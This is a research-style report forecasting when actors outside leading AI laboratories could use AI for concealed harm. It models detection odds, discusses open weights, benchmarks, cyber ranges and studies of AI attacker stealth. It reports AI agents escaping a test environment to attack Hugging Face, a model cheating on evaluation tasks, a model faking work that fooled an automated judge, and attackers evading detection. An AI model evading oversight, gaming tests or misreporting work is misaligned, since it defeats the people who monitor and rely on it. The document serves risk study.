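# Forecasting when AI lets actors outside the leading laboratories cause concealed harm

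## What is concealed harm, and from whom is it concealed?

Concealed harm is harm that a particular observer would stop, punish or greatly reduce if they saw it or knew who was behind it. Familiar kinds include fraud, espionage, covert propaganda and unclaimed military strikes, all of which predate artificial intelligence. But AI systems can now do some of the work involved, because they write software, carry out long tasks without supervision and take part in cyberattacks. The companies that build the most capable systems can monitor how customers use them, but other people and organisations can download somewhat weaker systems and run them without this monitoring. The forecasting question is when actors outside the leading laboratories will have AI systems able to cause concealed harm.

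A recent case shows that an observer may know only part of what happened in an attack. On 22 October 2026 the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, detected an attack on its computer systems. It took several applications offline and, according to Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026), confirmed the attack four days later after an initial investigation. The public heard of it on 19 November. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) described reports that payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements were disrupted for more than ten days. The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, called the attack an "AI-generated cyber campaign" but named neither the tool nor a motive, and knew of no ransom demand. The news outlet POLITICO identified the tool as Artex, a freely available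 program that uses language models to automate hacking. The EU had not previously reported a cyberattack using an AI tool, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026).

The Commission knew about the attack and AI's part in it, but the public still doesn't know who the attacker was. Regnier declined to name anyone, so it is unclear whether the investigators have a suspect.

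### Three forms of concealment

An act, the identity of whoever is behind it, or AI's role in it can be concealed. Governments have long had separate words for the first two. In American usage, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2019), clandestine activities are government operations conducted so as to assure secrecy. Covert operations "conceal the identity of or permit plausible denial by the sponsor", though the operation itself can be in plain view. A spy who copies files unnoticed for a year works clandestinely, while a government that arms rebels and denies it works covertly, even if the rebels' attacks are widely reported.

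The covert case depends on deniability, meaning that people see the harm but cannot show who caused it. Attribution means establishing who caused it, which requires more than suspicion. A ministry may be almost certain which neighbouring country attacked it and still lack the evidence to justify sanctions or a trial.

Hiding AI's role has no such history. Suppose a bank uncovers a fraud and the police arrest the fraudster, but nobody learns that a language model wrote the messages. The bank loses little by not knowing. However, the company that served the model has no reason to close the account, and the count of AI misuse is one too low, which matters to anyone forecasting from it. Sometimes people know that AI was involved but not which model. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, disclosed that an automated AI agent had broken into some of its systems, but it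 did not know which model the agent was using. Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that OpenAI acknowledged in a statement five days later that the agent was its own.

Concealment can be temporary. Someone stealing documents needs it until they have finished copying them, and a fraudster needs it until the money has moved. A perpetrator who fears retaliation may need to stay hidden for years. For intrusions into computer networks, the usual measure is dwell time, which is how long an intruder is inside before being discovered.

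An attack can sometimes succeed through speed instead of secrecy. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, quoted the FBI's finding that some intrusions with Artex went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. If defenders see such an attack but cannot react in time, the attack was not hidden, although the attacker may still be unknown.

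### Who is watching

The operator is whoever runs the AI system and can see its use. For a hosted model, which customers reach over the internet, the operator is the company that serves it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that this position allows the operator to check who its customers are, monitor for misuse and enforce rules of use. An operator can therefore act before there is a victim. But it often lacks context, since a request to test a network for weaknesses can look much the same whether or not the customer owns the network.

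When someone resells a company's AI service, the company may see only the reseller. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found attackers using either cheap open models or "illegal API resellers". The operator of a model can also be a victim. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes criminals taking over models that other people run.

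"Regulator" here means any public body that can detect, forbid or punish the harm, including police and intelligence services. Regulators see few individual requests to a model, but they can compare what happened to many victims. The FBI's public notice *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (5 December 2026) describes campaigns against several sectors of critical infrastructure since at least October, based on reports to the bureau and its own investigations. Comparing victims this way takes time and depends on them noticing the harm and reporting it.

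A victim sees its own machines, accounts and losses, but whoever caused the harm is elsewhere, so the victim can detect the harm without knowing who caused it. Hugging Face, for example, detected the intrusion into its systems without knowing whose model was responsible.

The public mostly learns what the others choose to publish. The Commission kept quiet for four weeks, and Regnier said this was because publicising defensive measures could make them less effective. In an influence operation, however, the public is the victim. Such an operation is an organised attempt to sway a public while hiding who is behind it, so people can read every post without knowing who is responsible.

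### Non-frontier actors and what AI adds

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Non-frontier actors are those that cannot build one, including smaller states, ordinary companies, criminal groups, armed groups and individuals. They have little else in common. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes six attributes for telling attackers apart: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money, and the time available.

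A smaller state may be strong on nearly all of those attributes except AI itself. It has an intelligence service, a budget and patience, and it doesn't need to hide from its own police. A company has staff and money, but a court can seize its assets. Criminal groups tend to know one trade well and want to continue in it. An armed group may have people and weapons but few programmers. An individual may have only skill and spare time.

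The same model gives each of these actors a different amount of uplift, which is how much more an actor can do with an AI system than with the tools it already had. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, explains uplift with ladders and gates. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is made up of the resources the actor can use to reach the gate, such as expertise, money, materials or access, and AI can add missing rungs. A model that writes propaganda supplies one rung, but the actor also needs a trusted audience, which the model does not provide. CSIS counts concealment among the things AI can increase, alongside speed, scale and reliability.

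Researchers measure uplift by comparing people who have different tools. In one study that CSIS cites, the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with a frontier model as for non-experts with only the internet. But a trial with 153 participants, which tested laboratory work instead of written plans, found that mid-2025 models had no significant effect on completing a multistage procedure.

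The comparison can also be between two models. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, randomly assigned participants to an older or a newer model and gave them all the same programming task. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on a single legitimate task, so it is evidence about productive work rather than crime. An actor can also gain uplift without gaining a new ability. The NCSC found that the tools in recent AI-assisted attacks gave a typical attacker nothing new, but that the attackers worked faster, more exhaustively and more cheaply.

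The best-known measure of the models themselves is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an AI agent is expected to succeed with a stated reliability, usually 50%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes the method as based on 228 software engineering tasks and gives an estimate of 4 minutes for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by November 2026 the time horizon of recent models was about a working week and was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

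*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out that a one-week horizon refers to the time a human expert would need, not to how long a model can work unattended. The top of the scale is also uncertain. METR's own researchers warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### When the user is also the operator

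An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numerical parameters that turn an input into an output. Developers can keep the weights private, sell access to the model through a service, or publish the weights for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls models with published weights open-weight models and gives Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples. Such models let poorer institutions do research they could not otherwise afford, and let users keep sensitive data on their own machines. They are months behind the leading models.

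A person who runs an open-weight model on their own machine is its operator. The rest of the forecast depends on this fact. A wrongdoer using a hosted model has to deceive the company that runs it, the regulator and the victim, and using a private copy removes the company from that list. Casper and colleagues note that the user can also remove the safeguards that came with the model.

A little arithmetic shows how much this is worth to a wrongdoer. Let *o*, *r* and *v* be the chances that the operator, the regulator and the victim each notice in time to matter. If the three chances are independent, the probability that nobody notices is

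(1 − *o*) × (1 − *r*) × (1 − *v*).

Running a private copy sets *o* to zero, which multiplies that probability by 1/(1 − *o*), whatever the values of *r* and *v*. If the company would have caught one misuse in ten, the wrongdoer's chance of going unnoticed rises by about 11%. The chance doubles if the company would have caught half, and grows tenfold if it would have caught nine in ten. Open weights therefore remove more protection where companies monitor well.

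Assuming independence probably understates the loss. A company that catches a misuser can warn the police or the intended victim, so its absence may also lower *r* and *v*. The company may also hold records that would later help with attribution. However, a wrongdoer who chooses the weaker model gives up some capability, and a clumsier attack is easier to notice. A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers is the model's operator and can monitor its use as any other operator can.

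Developers also cannot undo the release of an open-weight model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that, according to Casper and colleagues, is downloaded over 3 million times a month. Similarly, the developer of the software Artex took it down, but the FBI says copies and variants continue to spread. Artex works with any large language model, hosted or private. Regnier did not identify the AI behind the attack on the Commission, so outsiders cannot tell whether any company had a chance to notice the attack.

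### Five examples

The examples below differ in who has to be kept ignorant, and of what.

| Example | Who must not know | What stays hidden | What others can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud through a hosted model | The operator; the victim until the money has moved | The act at first, then the author; often AI's part too | The loss |
| Long-term espionage | The victim and the regulator | The act | Nothing, until someone finds the intruder |
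| A covert propaganda network | The public and the regulator; the operator if the model is hosted | The author, and often AI's part | The posts |
| An unclaimed drone strike | The victim and the regulator | The author; perhaps also whether the drone chose its own target | The damage |
| An AI agent acting against its operator's wishes | The operator | The act | Whatever reaches the victim |

Open weights affect the fraud example most, because anyone committing fraud through a hosted model has to get past a company that can read the requests. They affect the drone strike less, because the victim and the regulator rely mainly on physical evidence.

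The AI agent differs from the other cases because no human is trying to hide anything. The Hugging Face break-in is an example. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reported that OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face without OpenAI's employees directing the attack or, for several days, knowing of it. OpenAI is a leading laboratory, so this case does not count towards the forecast. But the same thing could happen at a small firm running a capable open-weight agent, probably with fewer people watching.

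### Harms that need publicity

Some harms fall outside the question because they work only if people know about them. A terrorist group that claims a bombing wants the public to know who did it. An extortionist who locks a hospital's files has to tell the hospital to get paid. AI may well make both easier, but a forecast of concealed harm should not count them.

Some crimes are only partly concealed. An extortion gang may spend weeks inside a network unseen before it sends a ransom note, and it still hides its members' names from the police afterwards. The weeks before the note are useful evidence of how long intruders can go unnoticed, even though the gang eventually reveals the crime to its victim.

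## Does usefulness at work make an AI system capable of concealed harm?

An AI system that does paid work well has many of the skills that concealed harm requires. But customers rarely mind how many drafts failed before the one they receive, and they can send work back if they find a mistake. For someone trying to stay hidden, a single mistake may ruin the whole effort if the wrong person sees it.

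Suppose a model builds a website for a shop and a page fails to load. The shopkeeper complains, and the model repairs it. If the same model were inside a stranger's network and a command failed, nobody would ask for a correction, and the failure might alert the network's owner.

The best-known tests of useful work are sensible ways to find out what a model can deliver, but a model can make many mistakes along the way and still pass. In METR's time-horizon tests, as a review on the blog emptysqua.re points out, models had no time limit and could fail only by submitting a wrong answer. The Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects, also allows revision. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a second AI agent that checks each piece of work as a demanding client would. The first agent revises until the second approves the work or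 the budget runs out.

### The chance of staying hidden

Suppose a harmful act takes *n* steps, and at each step there is a chance *q* that someone who could stop it notices. If the steps are independent, the chance that nobody notices any of them is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

| Steps (*n*) | Stays hidden if *q* = 1% | Stays hidden if *q* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 74% | 97% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% |
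| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

Over 300 steps, an actor is almost certain to be discovered if *q*, the chance of being noticed at each step, is 1%, but will probably stay hidden if it is 0.1%. For an even chance of staying hidden, *q* must be about 0.23%. For a 90% chance, *q* must be about 0.035%, or one noticed step in 2,850.

Becoming better at the work lowers *q*, but only up to a point, because observers can notice a step that went perfectly. An employee's account may open files that the employee has no reason to read, for example. Let *e* be the chance of a mistake at each step, *d* the chance that an observer notices a mistake, and *b* the chance that an observer notices a faultless step. Then

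*q* = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *b*.

In an invented example, a model makes mistakes in 2% of steps, and someone notices 40% of its mistakes and 0.2% of its faultless steps. The chance of being noticed at each step, *q*, is then about 1%, so the model has a 5% chance of staying hidden for 300 steps. Halving the error rate raises that chance to 17%. Eliminating mistakes entirely would raise it only to 55%, and further improvement at ordinary work would not help. The model would need a different skill, knowing what observers look for.

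When victims differ in how closely they watch, a forecast that applies the formula to their average detection rate will underestimate how often attackers go unnoticed. Suppose half of all victims watch closely, with *q* at 1.9%, and half barely watch, with *q* at 0.1%. The average is still 1%, but an attacker who picks a victim at random stays hidden 37% of the time instead of 5%, almost entirely because of the half who barely watch.

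### Many attempts

An actor with a poor chance against one target can try many. If each attempt has a 5% chance of staying hidden and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 stays hidden is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. On average, two or three stay hidden and the rest are discovered. AI makes this approach cheaper because running another copy of an agent costs much less than hiring another person.

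Real attempts are rarely independent. An actor tends to reuse tools, accounts and servers, so a victim who discovers one attempt can give the police what they need to find the others. When a company closes an account, it ends every attempt that depended on that account.

If all 50 attempts rely on one tool that defenders either recognise or don't, they succeed or fail together, and the chance that any succeeds is 5%, compared with 92% if the attempts were independent. If discovering one attempt exposes all the others before they have done their damage, every attempt has to stay hidden. The chance of that is effectively zero if each attempt has a 5% chance of staying hidden, and only about three in ten million if each has a 74% chance.

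A fraudster in a country that does not extradite may accept the 92%, because failed attempts have few consequences for them. An intelligence service would see the same campaign as a disaster, since 47 foreign organisations would have evidence against it.

### The case for treating usefulness as a guide

The skills that make an AI system useful at work overlap heavily with those needed for concealed harm. Writing software, planning a long project and winning over a stranger take the same abilities whether the purpose is honest or not, for a model as for a person. METR's time-horizon tasks include both cybersecurity and ordinary programming. CSIS notes that developers train models most heavily on skills that are easy to check, such as coding, and that cyberattackers can do all their work online. It cites a May 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute that the length of cyber tasks models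 can complete alone was doubling every few months. Models get better at work and at attacks for the same reason, and an attacker who makes fewer mistakes is harder to notice.

Some harms need so little skill that they can occur before a model is much use to an employer. A fraudster who sends ten thousand messages needs only a few replies, and most people who see through the message delete it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that employees of Epoch AI, a research institute, do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two leading models scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The AI-assisted attack on the European Commission had already happened by then, so a forecaster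 who waited for models to become good employees would have been too late.

Speed can also make up for a lack of stealth. Suppose an attack takes 300 steps with *q* at 1%, and defenders take as long to react as the attacker takes to complete 200 steps. Detection after the first 100 steps then comes too late to stop the attack, so the chance of success rises from 5% to 37%, even though each step is as likely to be noticed as before. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, which gives defenders less time to react.

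But defenders can use the same models. After the break-in by OpenAI's models, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days, according to CSIS. Better models may therefore raise *q* as well as lower it.

The argument for separating usefulness at work from concealed harm is strongest for long operations such as espionage, where the actor has to stay hidden through hundreds of steps. It is weak for quick attacks and mass fraud, though a forecast based on usefulness may still set the date for those too late.

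### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects well enough for a paying client. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, developed it with Scale Labs. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that it contains 240 projects from 358 verified freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. The projects cover architecture, product design, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications. The typical project took a professional 11.5 hours and the average was 28.9 hours, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

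Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's work at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. By July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, and in November Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

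Early reports put the July result at 16.1%. 新智元 explains that American export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects. The later figure matches 38 successes out of 240, so it probably includes the remaining 22 projects.

Some of the increase came from better working conditions. In the July tests, each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. A wrongdoer with a weaker computer and less money would get less from the same model.

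One project in the index involved something close to concealment. The client wanted a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, rendered from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, while its 3D model was crude. An evaluator could discover this only by opening the 3D file.

The Center for AI Safety had also built an automated judge to reduce the need for human evaluators, and tuned it until it agreed with them on older models. The judge reported a success rate of 17.9% for GPT-5.5, while human evaluators reported 6.3%. For Opus 4.8, it reported 18.8% against their 8.3%. The centre attributes the gap to the judge's poor use of the professional software. This is evidence that a model can fool an inspector who doesn't look closely, but the judge was not built to catch a wrongdoer, and the human evaluators did find the fake.

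The automation rate also omits the effect of safeguards. Anthropic says Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable, which anyone can use, has added protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations must apply to use Mythos. A member of the public can therefore use the skills behind the 41.3% automation rate without having unrestricted use of the model's skills in attack. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so this difference largely disappears there.

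### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its test tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and METR reads the 80% horizon from the same curve.

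The length of task an AI system can complete, called its time horizon, can be much shorter when it must succeed more often. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* argues that the 80% horizon is more useful for deciding how much work an agent can do without review. An actor who must avoid mistakes would want a horizon measured at an even higher success rate.

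METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones. It can be roughly estimated from GPT-5's two published horizons. If success follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, the 99% horizon would be about half a minute, roughly 1/280 of the 50% horizon. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, models' 99% horizon would take nearly two and a half years to reach today's 50% horizon. This estimate extrapolates one old model's curve far beyond the data, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

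Failures also tend to recur on the same tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only with the mixed tasks. An actor who knew in advance which tasks the model always gets right could rely on it much more than its average score would justify.

METR's current tasks can't reliably measure the newest models. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and the working-week horizon that journalists reported in November is well beyond that. Its recent assessments rely more on judgement. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked, based mainly on one demanding task and information that Anthropic supplied.

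Cheating also makes the scores harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with the same standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating attempts. METR could count only the cheating it found, so a model that hid its cheating better would have looked more capable.

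The two measures of usefulness differ on what makes work hard. On the Remote Labor Index, success does not fall as projects get longer. Current models finish in minutes some coding and digital art work that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. If success at one kind of paid work predicts success at another so poorly, it is a weak basis for predicting success at espionage.

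Neither measure includes anyone trying to catch and stop the model. They also don't record how many visible mistakes the model made before it succeeded, or whether an investigator could later work out who was responsible. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, and its researchers found that agents do worse when tasks are messy. A stranger's network, with undocumented systems and people who may respond, is likely to be messier than either test.

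### What each stage of an attack costs

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) looked for a measure closer to actual harm. They argued that the main danger of AI in cyberattacks is a collapse in the cost of stages that used to require rare skills or months of work. They proposed tracking those costs across a set of typical attacks, much as economists track inflation with a basket of groceries.

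To fill the basket they drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, by actors from over 20 countries. They chose seven patterns:

- phishing, which uses deceptive messages
- malicious software, including ransomware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a website or network
- interception of communications between two parties
- SQL injection, which abuses a website's database
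- zero-day attacks, which use flaws the software's maker does not know about
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages.

They then divided each attack into the same seven stages, from research on the target to the final theft or damage. A stage is a bottleneck if it makes up at least 10% of the total cost, and they recommend testing whether AI makes the bottlenecks cheaper.

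Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated what it would cost a Google security expert of median skill to repeat each of thirteen major attacks since 2010 without AI. Preparing the attack tools accounted for 36% of the cost on average, and researching the target for 19%. By this estimate, AI that halved the cost of preparing the tools would make the average attack only 18% cheaper, because the other costs would stay the same.

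The stages in which an intruder settles into a network and communicates with the software left there made up just under 10% of the estimated cost. The experts estimated only labour and equipment for attacks that had worked, and not the risk of discovery, so the low figure doesn't show that staying hidden is cheap. Long espionage can also be unusually expensive in the final stage, when the attacker does what they came to do. Where that stage was a bottleneck, it cost $525,000 on average, or $16,500 without the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, so the stage must have cost about $2.6 million for SolarWinds alone.

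The team also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which later models have long since overtaken, on 50 challenges, and it solved 11. It solved 40% of the challenges that tested avoiding detection or blame, but only about 6% of those that required exploiting a software flaw. The researchers suggest that the first kind may have depended less on long sequences of exact commands. The percentages are rough because there were so few challenges, but they give some reason to doubt that AI systems must learn to exploit software flaws before they can learn to avoid detection.

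Rodriguez and colleagues found that existing tests concentrated on exploiting flaws and often neglected evasion (avoiding detection) and persistence (keeping access over time). These two abilities determine *q* and how many steps an intruder can take. Researchers have since begun to test how visible AI attackers are. The framework also has a gap, because the 12,000 attempts are only those that Google recorded, and attempts that nobody noticed could not influence which attacks went into the basket.

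### Measuring people with and without AI

A cost estimate doesn't show what a particular person could do with a model. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose measuring harmful uplift directly, through experiments with people. They would compare people working with and without the AI system, and also have the system attempt the task alone to see whether people contribute anything or merely pass on its answer.

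Their main measure is a ratio, *U* = *HA* / *H*, where *H* is how well people do without AI and *HA* is how well they do with it. A value of 1 means no uplift, and 5 means people do five times as well. If people cannot do the task at all without AI, the ratio is infinite. The researchers treat this as a sign that the model has created a new ability and needs the closest scrutiny.

The ratio works well when success is rare. If a novice stays hidden 2% of the time alone and 10% with AI, *U* is 5. But the ratio understates how much AI helps actors who are already skilled. An intelligence service that stays hidden 80% of the time can never have a *U* above 1.25, even if AI cuts the share of its operations that are discovered from 20% to 5%. For concealed harm, it would make sense to report the fall in discoveries as well.

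Results from different studies need converting to a common measure before anyone compares them. In the virology study that CSIS cites, the odds of success with AI were 4.7 times the odds without it. The probability of success rises by a smaller factor, which depends on how many people succeed without AI. If 10% succeeded without AI, 34% would succeed with it, giving a *U* of 3.4. If 40% succeeded without AI, *U* would be only 1.9.

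Vaccaro and colleagues criticise existing uplift studies for small samples and missing comparison groups. They want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to commit real attacks, so the experiments need safe substitute tasks. Researchers would first have to show that performance on a substitute predicts performance on similar tasks. This is especially difficult for concealment, because a realistic test needs observers who are looking for the attempt but don't know when it will come.

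Such experiments take months, and new models come out more often than that. The researchers therefore suggest using a model's scores on ordinary benchmarks to predict its harmful uplift, and repeating the human experiments as spot checks. Fitting that prediction would also directly test the link between usefulness and concealed harm. If scores on paid work predicted how often people using AI stay hidden, forecasters could use the Remote Labor Index as an early warning.

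## How well do AI attackers avoid detection and blame?

Most tests of AI attackers measure whether they can break into a network, not whether defenders would notice. The few tests that measure detection suggest that AI attackers are still fairly easy to detect, though defenders often fail to stop the ones they detect. Even when defenders detect an attack, investigators may blame the wrong group, because an AI agent can copy some of the habits they use to recognise a known group.

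### What cyber ranges leave out

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people test attacks and defences. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds ranges to see how far a model can carry an attack on its own. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. The attack takes human professionals about 20 hours. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

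AISI says its ranges lack active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts, and it has warned that they may be easier targets than real networks. Tests on such ranges show whether a model can complete all *n* steps of an attack, but they don't measure *q*, the chance that someone notices a given step.

On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. The network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders did not plant a route for the models to find, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs and that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The NCSC called the result "a significant step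 up in cyber capability" (KBY Technologies, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, 2026).

None of these results measures stealth. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching, so nobody could have caught the models during the attacks. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

However, speed can make up for a lack of stealth. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. A company that reviews its alerts once a day might not learn of such an attack until it was over.

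### Better at attacking, but not at hiding

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, worked with OpenAI to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the newer model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while the older one solved 34. In long, multi-stage attacks, the newer model's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for the older one. But on short challenges that tested evasion, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%.

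The same two models differed sharply on Zero Energy, where one completed 11 runs and the other none. A large gain in attacking skill therefore came with almost no measured gain in evasion. This evidence is thin. Irregular had only 22 short challenges, which covered two other skills as well as evasion, so it could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of those 22 challenges at least once. It always succeeded at the two skills other than evasion, so the two challenges it never solved must both have tested evasion. It succeeded only sometimes on at least some of the remaining evasion challenges, and a failed attempt in a real intrusion may alert the victim.

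*StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) tested how AI agents behave under neutral instructions that don't mention hiding. The researchers gave eight models 14 small simulated services to attack, and three AI judges reviewed everything each agent did. The agents completed the task in 68% of 771 runs. In 44% of all runs, they completed it and the judges also considered them stealthy. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, did both in 54% of its runs.

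The models that completed the most tasks were not the stealthiest. Kimi K3 succeeded in 92% of its runs, and the judges passed 57% of those successes for stealth. Trinity Large Thinking succeeded in 41% of its runs, but the judges passed 85% of its successes. Weaker models may have completed the tasks in which the obvious solution was also a quiet one. The judges passed every run on one task, where all runs succeeded, but none on another, where 70% succeeded.

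At least 50% of the runs by each of Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, which Dawson and Wood classify as non-frontier models, were both stealthy and successful. So on these tasks, an actor without access to a leading model would have been nearly as stealthy as one with access.

The scores are only a rough guide to whether a real defender would notice. No monitoring software or human security team took part, and all three judge models were also among the eight being tested. The judges were unanimous in 88% of cases, but they could all have been wrong. They penalised damage as well as visibility. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol deleted all five existing user accounts after it had already obtained what the task asked for. A victim would surely notice that, but it suggests carelessness more than an inability to hide.

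### Agents told to be stealthy

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) added AI agents as defenders to cyber ranges. Most of the team work for Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company. They told the attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, to operate stealthily, but it was noisy and the defenders detected it readily. The researchers note that their results probably overstate how well defenders would detect a quieter attacker.

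Four contests took place on two professional ranges. One range simulated a company's network of about 20 machines. The other, a military exercise, simulated a healthcare provider and a government agency with about 15 machines between them.

On the company network, one defender noticed the attacker after about two hours and the other after about 20 minutes. The attacker won both times, and took more machines from the quicker defender (11) than from the slower one (six). On the military network, one defender noticed after 32 minutes and contained the attack 16 minutes later. The other never noticed, but the attacker still took no machines because the network's existing protections held.

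Defenders who noticed an attack therefore did not reliably stop it. If a defender cannot remove an intruder even after noticing it, the intruder would gain little from better stealth.

The defenders also had advantages that most security teams lack: a 30-minute head start on the attacker, full documentation of the network, and administrative access to its machines.

### Imitating state hacking groups

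In June 2026, much of the same team published a larger experiment, *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), which had AI agents imitate five known hacking groups. "APT" stands for advanced persistent threat, the security industry's term for a skilled group that pursues a target over a long period, often for a government. APT28, APT29 and APT44 belong to Russian intelligence services, APT41 is sponsored by the Chinese state, and Lazarus Group works for the North Korean state.

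Claude Opus 4.6 was again the attacker. On each network, it played each group twice, once against a defender running Opus 4.6 and once against one running alias2-mini, a smaller model made by Alias Robotics. The attacker had about five and a half hours in each of the 20 runs. It compromised the company network in all 10 runs there, taking over between two and 12 machines each time. All 10 runs on the military network ended with the defence holding or in stalemate.

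The distinction between a compromise and a defence is a little less clear than it sounds. The researchers counted as a compromise one company run in which the attacker took two machines at the edge of the network and got no further. They counted one military run as a defence even though the attacker also took two machines, after the defender's session had ended.

The time limit may also partly explain the military result. In the earlier study, the same model needed about 48 hours over five sessions to take over that network with no defender. But Balassone and colleagues say the attackers had run out of useful ideas well before time was up.

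The table shows how long each defender took to notice the attacker.

| Group imitated | Company network, Opus 4.6 defending | Company network, alias2-mini defending | Military network, Opus 4.6 defending | Military network, alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT28 | 30 min | 8 min | 90 min | No figure |
| APT29 | 2 h 1 min | 35 min | 35 min | 16 min |
| APT41 | 21 min | Never | 23 min | Never |
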